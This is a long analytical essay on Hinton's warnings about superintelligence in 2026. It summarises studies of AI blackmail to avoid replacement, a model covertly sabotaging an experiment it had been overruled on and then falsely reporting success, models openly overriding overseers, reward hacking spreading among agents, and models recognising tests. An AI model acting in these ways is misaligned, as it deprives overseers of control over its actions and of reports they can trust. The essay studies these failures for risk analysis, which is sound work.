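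The last step, that a smarter system would win, is extrapolation. Hinton's precedents involve people and animals, and in none of them did the less intelligent side design the more intelligent one. AI developers choose how to train a system, and they can copy it, test it and look inside it before letting it act. These are considerable advantages, but nobody knows how much they would help against a system far smarter than the developers.

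### Maternal instincts

Hinton's one example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. In Las Vegas, he proposed that developers stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like maternal instincts, so that it would want to protect people.

A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get fed by crying, but it can't stop her from taking away the scissors. People in the baby's position would have lost control of AI, and Hinton seems to accept this. His proposal is more a way for people to be safe without control than a way to keep it. In the Atlantic interview that Ma recounts, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because that is how to get things done.

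One objection is that a system able to rewrite itself might remove the instinct. Rogelberg quotes Hinton's answer that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they wouldn't want people to die. A mother offered a pill that would stop her loving her child would refuse it, because she loves the child now. The survival subgoal rests on the same kind of reasoning, since a system that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it. Anyone who fears AI because of that reasoning therefore has some reason to share Hinton's hope.

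But this argument only covers deliberate removal of the instinct. A system that redesigned itself many times could also lose it by mistake. If the instinct had a 99% chance of surviving each redesign, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100, although a careful system might check its work and do better. And if developers got the instinct slightly wrong, so that the AI protected people by confining them, the AI would resist correction for the same reason. The argument also applies only to "most of them", and one exception might be enough to cause a disaster.

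Hinton is not certain of his answer. In Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Somebody also has to instil the disposition first. The closest thing to an experiment on this is the training developers already use to give their models good values, which was not working very well in 2025.

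### The blackmail tests

Hinton said on the radio that AI systems had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. He was referring to *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in 2025. Each model in the study played Alex, an AI that monitors email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. In the main version, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests. Alex then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle Johnson would replace it later that day with a system that shared the new aims. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair, though nobody suggested that Alex should use this information.

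The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. They also tried a version in which Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities as Alex. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Blackmail rate with a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with a threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% |
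| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 0% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaved as Hinton's argument predicts. It resisted being replaced when replacement would have defeated its goal, and almost never otherwise. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain, because it usually resorted to blackmail even when its successor would have continued the same work. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the emails. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it, so they were not restrained by the understanding that Hinton attributes to a smart AI in his carbon dioxide example.

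The setting was contrived. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also removed the alternatives by specifying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive and the board could not be reached. Anthropic reported that models generally preferred ethical means when they had any. Because the 96% rate came from a scenario designed to make that model misbehave, it doesn't show how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, whom Willison quotes, said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

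Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The trainers of a chimpanzee called Nim unconsciously prompted his signs, and other researchers recorded impressive anecdotes without checking whether chance could explain them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions and describe models in overly human terms.

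The complaint about experimental controls applies less to the blackmail study. No model blackmailed anyone when Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat, so that pressure did cause the behaviour. However, the models may have been playing along with what they took to be a story. To investigate this, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. This is some evidence that it was not only acting, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

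The instruction also greatly reduced blackmail overall. Claude Opus 4 reached no conclusion in 13.8% of the 500 runs, and even if it had blackmailed in all of those inconclusive runs, its overall blackmail rate would have been about 30%. When a few added lines change a result this much, the result is poor evidence of how often a model will do something, though it is still good evidence that the model can.

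In 2025 Anthropic knew of no comparable case outside simulations. At least one similar incident has happened since. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent tried to coerce a real person, although its survival was not at stake.

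### What better training achieved

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude had resorted to blackmail and how to stop it. It attributes the behavior mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats. When Claude had to act as an agent with tools, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

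Researchers experimented on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before Anthropic published its blackmail study, so the training data could not have included anything about it. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1%.

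The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These were much less like the tests, because the AI had nothing at stake and took no action. They worked as well as the best of the earlier examples with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these techniques on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the tests.

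This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to care about people, because the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But a score of zero can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail because it had been trained on situations like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a speaker recalls that Anthropic seemed to have "magically solved alignment" in Sonnet 4.5, until it became clear that the model was recognising the tests.

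Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. That is a serious omission, because an attempt to cheat on a test led to the attack on Hugging Face.

It is also unclear how well good values survive the later training that makes models more capable. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, but they deliberately chose exercises that rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about AI behaviour tended to disappear once the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so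 the results don't contradict each other. Values might persist when later training reinforces them and fade when it doesn't. The good scores of Anthropic's production models, which have been through the whole training process, are the best evidence that developers can keep values from fading.

AI may also speed up the work of fixing faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each fault already had a benchmark to measure it, and this kind of automated researcher can't fix a fault that nobody has noticed.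 Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

### Failures outside the old tests

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues searched for new faults in AI models and found several. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as an AI lab's research agent. It had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, but the project leader had overruled it. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros. The training then ran normally but removed nothing, and the agent reported success. It admitted this only when the leader questioned it directly.

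Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one. Ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the other models interfered openly instead. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so without permission in 13 of 20 runs.

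These models acted on an ethical concern about the experiment, which complicates the idea of maternal instincts. An AI that cares strongly about something has a reason to overrule people it thinks are harming what it cares about. Developers who want both good values and obedience may have to decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

AI agents can also become more likely to cheat after seeing other agents do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, but they were forbidden to write code just to pass the test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen the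 system accept a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the others.

More encouragingly, Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that a cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Still, a developer who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how much they will cheat together.

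By the end of the year, Anthropic's own researchers sounded less confident. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had shown that training can generalise well if the material is good enough, but Lindsey's account suggests developers can't rely on this. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the simplest ways to catch it misbehaving, but it was becoming less reliable as models improved. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

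### Can people control today's models?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest assessment of what was known about keeping AI under control. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. It concluded that current systems could not cause people to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. But the systems were improving in relevant areas and were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

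Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face had more of the abilities needed for a loss of control than the experts could have observed when they wrote. Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed more break-ins in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Still, people could stop the July attack, so they had not lost control.

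People are much worse at predicting what models will do. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what its cybersecurity incidents revealed. This is evidence against LeCun's view that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, harmful surprises.

Specialists can still disagree about how aligned these models are, partly because they apply different standards. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose reports sometimes convince reviewers that they did things they didn't do. A model can do this without having hostile aims. False reports of success would be a serious problem for developers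 who hope to hand safety research to AI, even if nothing worse ever happened.

### Would present methods work on a superintelligence?

Nobody can test directly whether present methods would control a superintelligence, because none exists. The main reason for doubt is that most of these methods require people to recognise bad behaviour. A person can see that blackmail is wrong, but may not be able to tell whether a superintelligence's design for a power station contains a deliberate flaw. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, makes this point about monitoring and about training that removes incentives for a takeover. Even optimists about these techniques typically expect them to stop working once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the techniques could plausibly all fail before AI is broadly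 superhuman.

Using several safeguards adds less protection than it seems to if they would fail together. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. If all three safeguards depend on people recognising the same kind of flaw, the chance that they all fail could be close to one in ten.

The best hope for present methods is that developers can work up to a superintelligence gradually, using each generation of models to help align a slightly more capable one. Work by Chen and colleagues and Anthropic's June experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one offer some support for this approach. But an undetected fault in one generation would affect the work on the next. The June result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

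According to ASIS International, Bengio and colleagues found that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control varied greatly, with some calling it implausible. But nobody has shown that present methods would be enough, so Hinton's claim is correct on this point. Kutasov and colleagues, who work for a company that would profit from a solution, had just reported one of the more encouraging results in the field when they wrote that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem".

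### Could any method work?

Hinton's argument shows that many goals would give a system a reason to resist control, but not that control is impossible. A system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a superintelligence could in principle care about people, or even want them to be able to correct it.

Developers would still have to produce such a system and know that they had succeeded. A superintelligent system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same perfect score as one that really cares about people, if it recognised every test. To tell them apart, researchers would need tests that it couldn't recognise, or a reliable way to read its aims from its internal workings. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding those workings, but Lindsey reports that it has moved towards research that could help within about 6 to 18 months.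 That is a reasonable response to this year's incidents, but it leaves less effort for developing a method that might work on a superintelligence.

Some forms of control may be harder to achieve than safety. People might build an AI that would never want to hurt them and still be unable to shut it down, as in Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby. Accepting that outcome would allow more possible solutions than insisting on an off switch, but people would have to be much surer of the AI's values before turning it on.

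## September and October 2026: Jensen Huang's objection and what the odds rest on

No superintelligence exists to test, so anyone judging how dangerous one would be has to estimate. In September, Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, publicly attacked Hinton's best-known estimate, a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Nvidia designs the chips behind much of the AI industry, and by then it was the most valuable company in the world.

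### Huang's case

Huang had been dismissing such warnings since at least July, when he called talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. In a CBS interview in September he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* describes him as rejecting predictions of destruction within a few years. Jacob Coxon had made a claim about the same period, writing on leaving Anthropic that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% covers several decades, so somebody could accept it and still agree with Huang about 2030.

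Huang criticised Hinton directly on 23 September, when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about the 10% figure on a New York Times podcast. He replied that it was "not grounded on science" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*) and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He also said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He thought such talk did harm, for example by scaring young people away from college because they expected AI to take their jobs.

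His alternative was to treat safety as an engineering problem. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he saw two faults in the attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI had not isolated its agents properly, and nobody had told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. The second fault is harder to fix than it sounds. Vaid had told his agents that cheating was off limits, and nearly all of them cheated anyway after seeing a teammate get away with it.

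Despite his objection, Huang supported outside safety auditors and told Klein that if labs really couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its designs and 20% into producing them, whereas most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable, and he expected the labs to reverse that split. A lab that did this on a fixed budget would cut its spending on capabilities to a quarter. That could easily be a bigger slowdown than anything Amodei has asked for, although Huang would presumably expect budgets to grow.

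Huang disagrees with Amodei about why labs don't already behave like this. The employees who signed the July letter said competition stopped each company from slowing down alone. Huang rejected that, saying nobody was forcing the labs to ship untested products and that those who did already faced civil and possibly criminal liability. He is right that no law compels a lab to hurry, but a lab that slows down can still lose customers and staff to a faster rival. Klein also doubted that the labs could be trusted to police themselves.

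### Who gains from which answer

Huang told CBS that the people issuing the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He suspected they wanted relief from existing law, and told Klein he had never before heard chief executives say they needed such relief to pace themselves. Amodei had suggested an antitrust waiver, but the accusation doesn't fit Hinton, who has no AI company to protect from antitrust law.

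The same question arises about Huang. Axios points out that the more AI grows, and the fewer restrictions it faces, the more chips he can sell. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese account of the podcast, Huang said that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year, and that the world might eventually need a billion times as much computing as before. A cap on training runs, or enough public fear of AI to block new data centres, would threaten that business.

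Huang's financial interest does not conflict with safety as such. He told Klein that the computing power labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold, and Nvidia would sell the chips for that too. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a sincere techno-optimist. Both are probably true, but neither affects whether the 10% estimate is well founded.

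### The radiologists

Huang's best evidence against Hinton's forecasts is a prediction Hinton made in 2016. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that the technical prediction largely came true, and AI is now used in nearly every part of radiology. Yet there is still a shortage of radiologists. Hinton has since admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis.

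Huang explains the mistake by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. Reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, and the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease. He argues that AI let radiologists handle more cases, which raised hospitals' revenue and the demand for radiologists. Patients would now be worse off if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, so Huang has a fair point that a confident wrong forecast can do damage.

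The case also shows that Hinton can be roughly right about what machines will be able to do and still be wrong about what will follow. A forecast of extinction requires both kinds of prediction, and there are many steps between building a system that outthinks people and human extinction at which somebody might notice, refuse or intervene. Hospitals, however, could adopt AI at their own pace and keep their doctors, whereas people might not get to choose the pace if Hinton is right about what a superintelligence would want.

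One failed forecast doesn't justify a claim about "all of his predictions". Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong. His students trained their 2012 contest winner on Nvidia graphics cards, and Nvidia has profited from the results ever since. Hinton's errors have not all been alarmist, either. His forecast that radiologists would be replaced was too early, but he later thought his early forecasts for general, human-like AI had been much too slow. His record is a reason to doubt his dates, which could be too early or too late.

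### Hinton's reply

Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said someone would not get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as something people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier, and added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

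Hinton may have replied before that. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese technology column, recounts his answer to the claim that the chance is zero, without saying when or where he gave it. He said nobody could assess the risk scientifically because nothing like it had happened before, so everyone was going by instinct. He found it interesting that people's instincts tended to agree with their financial interests. By late November, according to 21世纪经济报道's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report, he was also arguing that researchers who believed in the danger and kept quiet would be the irresponsible ones.

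The two men, then, hardly disagree about how well founded the number is. Hinton had told CNN in August, six weeks before the podcast, that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Huang never explains how he arrived at zero. Zero may be close enough for the next four years, but a lack of evidence for 10% over several decades would leave 0% equally unsupported.

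Even if Hinton isn't making a prediction, he is at least claiming that the risk from AI is far larger than the risks people routinely ignore. People board buses every day knowing that some crash, because the chance on any one trip is tiny. His comparison wouldn't be persuasive if the risk from AI were one in ten million. The comparison is also misleading because a passenger who refuses to board can usually wait for the next bus with little inconvenience, whereas people whom AI would have cured might die because of a delay.

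### What Hinton has said since 2023

Hinton's figures look steadier than they are, because the number has stayed near 10% while the event and the period have moved.

| When | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophic consequences for humanity | none reported |
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% | human extinction | 30 years |
| September 2026 (BBC) | above 10% | human extinction | 10 years |
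| 14 September 2026 (Radio National) | well above 1%, well below 99% | AI disaster | none reported |
| 13 October 2026 (The Guardian) | 10% to 20% | human extinction | the coming decades |
| 21 October 2026 (El País) | 1% | AI will "destroy us" | none reported |

Hinton gave the December 2024 figure on the BBC's Today programme. When Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor, remarked that the figure was going up, Hinton agreed that any change was upwards, 字母榜 reports.

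If the risk were spread evenly over time, a 10% chance over 30 years would be about 3.5% per decade, and a 20% chance about 7%. More than 10% in a single decade is therefore a considerably gloomier forecast than the one he gave in 2024, though it sounds the same. The risk is unlikely to be even, however, because someone who expects superintelligence in about ten years would expect little danger before then and much more afterwards.

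The September entry comes from 字母榜, which says he said on the BBC's Newsnight that it was silly and rash to put the chance at 1%. Semafor reported a milder remark to the BBC that month, in which he responded to Evan Hubinger's figure by calling 10% a "not unreasonable estimate".

The last entry is the hardest to explain. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) is an El País interview conducted in Tenerife, and its headline quotes him as saying he is not a doomer and thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will destroy us. Eight days earlier the Guardian had printed 10% to 20%, and on Radio National he had put the risk well above 1%. He might have changed his mind or meant a narrower event, or the headline might have dropped a qualification such as "at least". Whatever the reason, a tenfold difference within eight days supports his description of these numbers as wild guesses.

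The claim Huang was answering also varies between accounts. Scribner describes the estimate that Klein put to him as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin describes Hinton's figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. These are different outcomes, since billions of people could survive a societal collapse.

### How people arrive at a number

AI researchers call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or people's loss of control over society. In the estimates it collected, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Amodei 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun gives no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

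Many people estimate the odds by intuition. A more careful method is to break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, a 50% chance that people then fail to control it, and a 40% chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone, which gives 16%. Another forecaster says 50%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.5%. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any step, but their answers differ by a factor of 32. Writing out the steps doesn't make the inputs any more scientific, but the two forecasters can now see that they disagree most about control, and discuss that.

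People also base their estimates partly on one another's. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, and that he gave a lower figure because other experts were less worried. This is a sensible way to allow for his own mistakes, but it means his 10% to 20% partly reflects their opinions. Anyone who counts it as an independent estimate alongside theirs is counting their opinions twice.

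### What surveys found

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, also asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

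Other respondents answered a narrower question about how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%. It should have been no higher than the 5% given for the broader question, because every extinction caused by uncontrolled AI is also an extinction caused by AI. Mentioning loss of control probably gave people a story to picture, and a vivid story feels more likely.

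The sample may also have skewed the results. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. The survey would overstate the field's concern if researchers worried about AI were more likely to respond, or understate it if they had lost patience with surveys. Publishing at AI conferences also shows expertise in building models, but not in how societies survive disasters.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on a simple questionnaire. It recruited 80 experts, some of them AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests to forecast events such as elections and wars. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

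| Forecast for 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Within each group, the estimate is at least four times as high when the event is the death of a tenth of humanity instead of extinction. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, which suggests that they didn't disagree merely because one was unaware of the other's reasons.

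It's not obvious which group deserves more trust. People who fear AI are more likely to specialise in its risks, so the experts are partly self-selected. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to 2100. Both groups also badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%, but AI did reach that standard by then. However, underestimating how fast AI improves doesn't prove that someone is wrong about whether it will kill people.

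In October 2026 a commission of 35 experts for the medical journal The Lancet ranked threats to human health up to 2100 by severity, without giving percentages. It put malicious use of AI at the top alongside nuclear conflict, 字母榜 reports. The commission thought these threats still unlikely, but irreversible if they happened. Its ranking can't replace Hinton's figure, because it concerns people who use AI to do harm, whereas he mostly has in mind AI that acts against people's wishes.

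### Why the past cannot supply the answer

Huang is right that the 10% isn't based on research, but no amount of the kind of research insurers do could produce a better number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because it has records of millions of houses. There is only one humanity, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there are no such records to use.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from AI. AI research has existed as a field for about 70 years, and it has not killed everyone. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years and its chance is the same every year, a statistical rule of thumb puts that chance below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For AI, the limit is roughly 4% a year, or about 35% over a decade, so the record can't exclude Hinton's figure even if the risk was constant. The risk clearly wasn't constant, because a chess program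 from 1990 could not have killed anyone, and its safety is no evidence about a system that outthinks its makers. The record is also limited because people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. A listener might find two forecasters equally credible, one who puts the risk for the next decade at 20% and one who puts it at 1%. The first gives a safe decade an 80% chance and the second gives it 99%. If the decade passes safely, the listener should then give the first forecaster a 45% chance of having been right, down only slightly from 50%. A disaster would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Smaller events are more informative. Researchers can count how often agents break out of tests and check whether better training makes this rarer, and those results should change people's estimates of the individual steps.

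### Deciding without a known probability

People can often decide well without knowing the odds, by working out how high the odds would have to be to change their decision. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

If *p* is the chance of catastrophe when nobody slows down, a slowdown that cuts this chance by a quarter lowers it by *p*/4. If the slowdown also loses 0.5% as much value as a catastrophe would destroy, it is worthwhile when *p*/4 is greater than 0.5%, or when *p* is above 2%. If it loses 5% instead, *p* has to be above 20%. In general, a slowdown that removes a fraction *r* of the risk and loses a fraction *c* of what a catastrophe would destroy is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*r*.

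| A slowdown removes this much of the risk | Worthwhile above this risk, if it costs 0.5% | Worthwhile above this risk, if it costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 2% | 20% |
| a tenth | 5% | 50% |
| a twentieth | 10% | never |

If a slowdown has the lower cost and removes a quarter of the risk, Hinton's 10% and 20% are both well above the threshold for slowing down. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, at 3%, would also slow down, but the median superforecaster would not, nor would someone who believed the 1% in the El País headline. At the higher cost, Hinton's 20% is just enough for a slowdown to break even. People who can't agree on *p* may therefore make more progress by arguing about what a slowdown costs and how much risk it removes.

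Those are hard questions too, but they have more evidence behind them. A loss of 0.5% could mean, for example, that a one-year delay to medical cures leads to 40 million deaths that AI would have prevented, out of the roughly eight billion people alive. A two-year delay would double the loss to 1% and the threshold to 4%. The threshold is lower for somebody who also cares about future generations, because extinction would destroy far more than eight billion lives and the deaths from delay would be a smaller fraction of what is at stake. It is also lower for somebody who thinks AI will cure little in its early years, because a delay would then cause fewer deaths.

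How much of the risk a slowdown would remove is just as disputed. Companies that slow down and use the time for alignment might well remove a quarter of it. If Chinese labs overtake them, or if they spend the time on products, they might remove hardly any. If a less careful developer takes the lead, *r* could even be negative, and then no value of *p* would justify the slowdown. Amodei wants export controls and agreements among rivals for this reason. The possibility is also a better objection to a badly designed slowdown than Huang's remark that Hinton's number is unscientific.

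Someone who thinks the risk might equally well be 1% or 19% should make this decision as though it were 10%, because the expected benefit of slowing down depends on the mean. Uncertainty about *p* is therefore not by itself a reason to do nothing. It also matters whether a survey figure is a mean or a median. With a threshold of 10%, the researchers' median answer of 5% would count against a slowdown, while their mean of about 16% would count in favour.

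The calculation also depends on treating *p* as something people can change. If the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, as Amodei argued in November, a p(doom) with no conditions attached is ambiguous. In the example, a forecaster who expects companies to race would say 10%, and one who expects them to slow down would say 7.5%, though they agree completely about the technology. Hinton's figures are ambiguous in this way, since he gives them partly to persuade people to act. If enough people did, his figures would be too high. Amodei wrote that nobody can ever reduce the risks to precisely zero.

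## Mid-September to December 2026: what Hinton asked for and what was done

On 16 September, two days after his radio interview, Hinton went to Washington for a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Hinton addressed the senators at the Capitol and then spoke to journalists, Ma reports. In October he told a podcast that the meeting had made him slightly more optimistic about politicians, though he thought the senators who chose to attend were more worried about AI than the rest of Congress, Huxiu reports.

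### The kill switch

That evening, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. He needed unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

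Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before regulating it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Senator Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Recent history supports his concern, since Chuck Schumer brought lawmakers and technology executives together in 2023 to plan for AI, and Congress had put no guardrails on its development since, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul's worry about prescription software is easier to address, because a bill can define which models count as advanced. One objection doesn't show how the whole Senate would have voted, but Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

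Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch won't keep working in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Digital Journal's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders told the BBC that kill switches might need to be mandatory. They could both be right if the co-founder meant the next few years and Hinton meant superintelligence.

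A kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have shut down its agents in July, but it took days to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Kennedy's bill would not have changed that. He said companies would decide when to shut down their models, although The News International describes the bill as giving the government that power. The bill covers models that companies sell, and OpenAI never meant to release the more capable of the two models involved.

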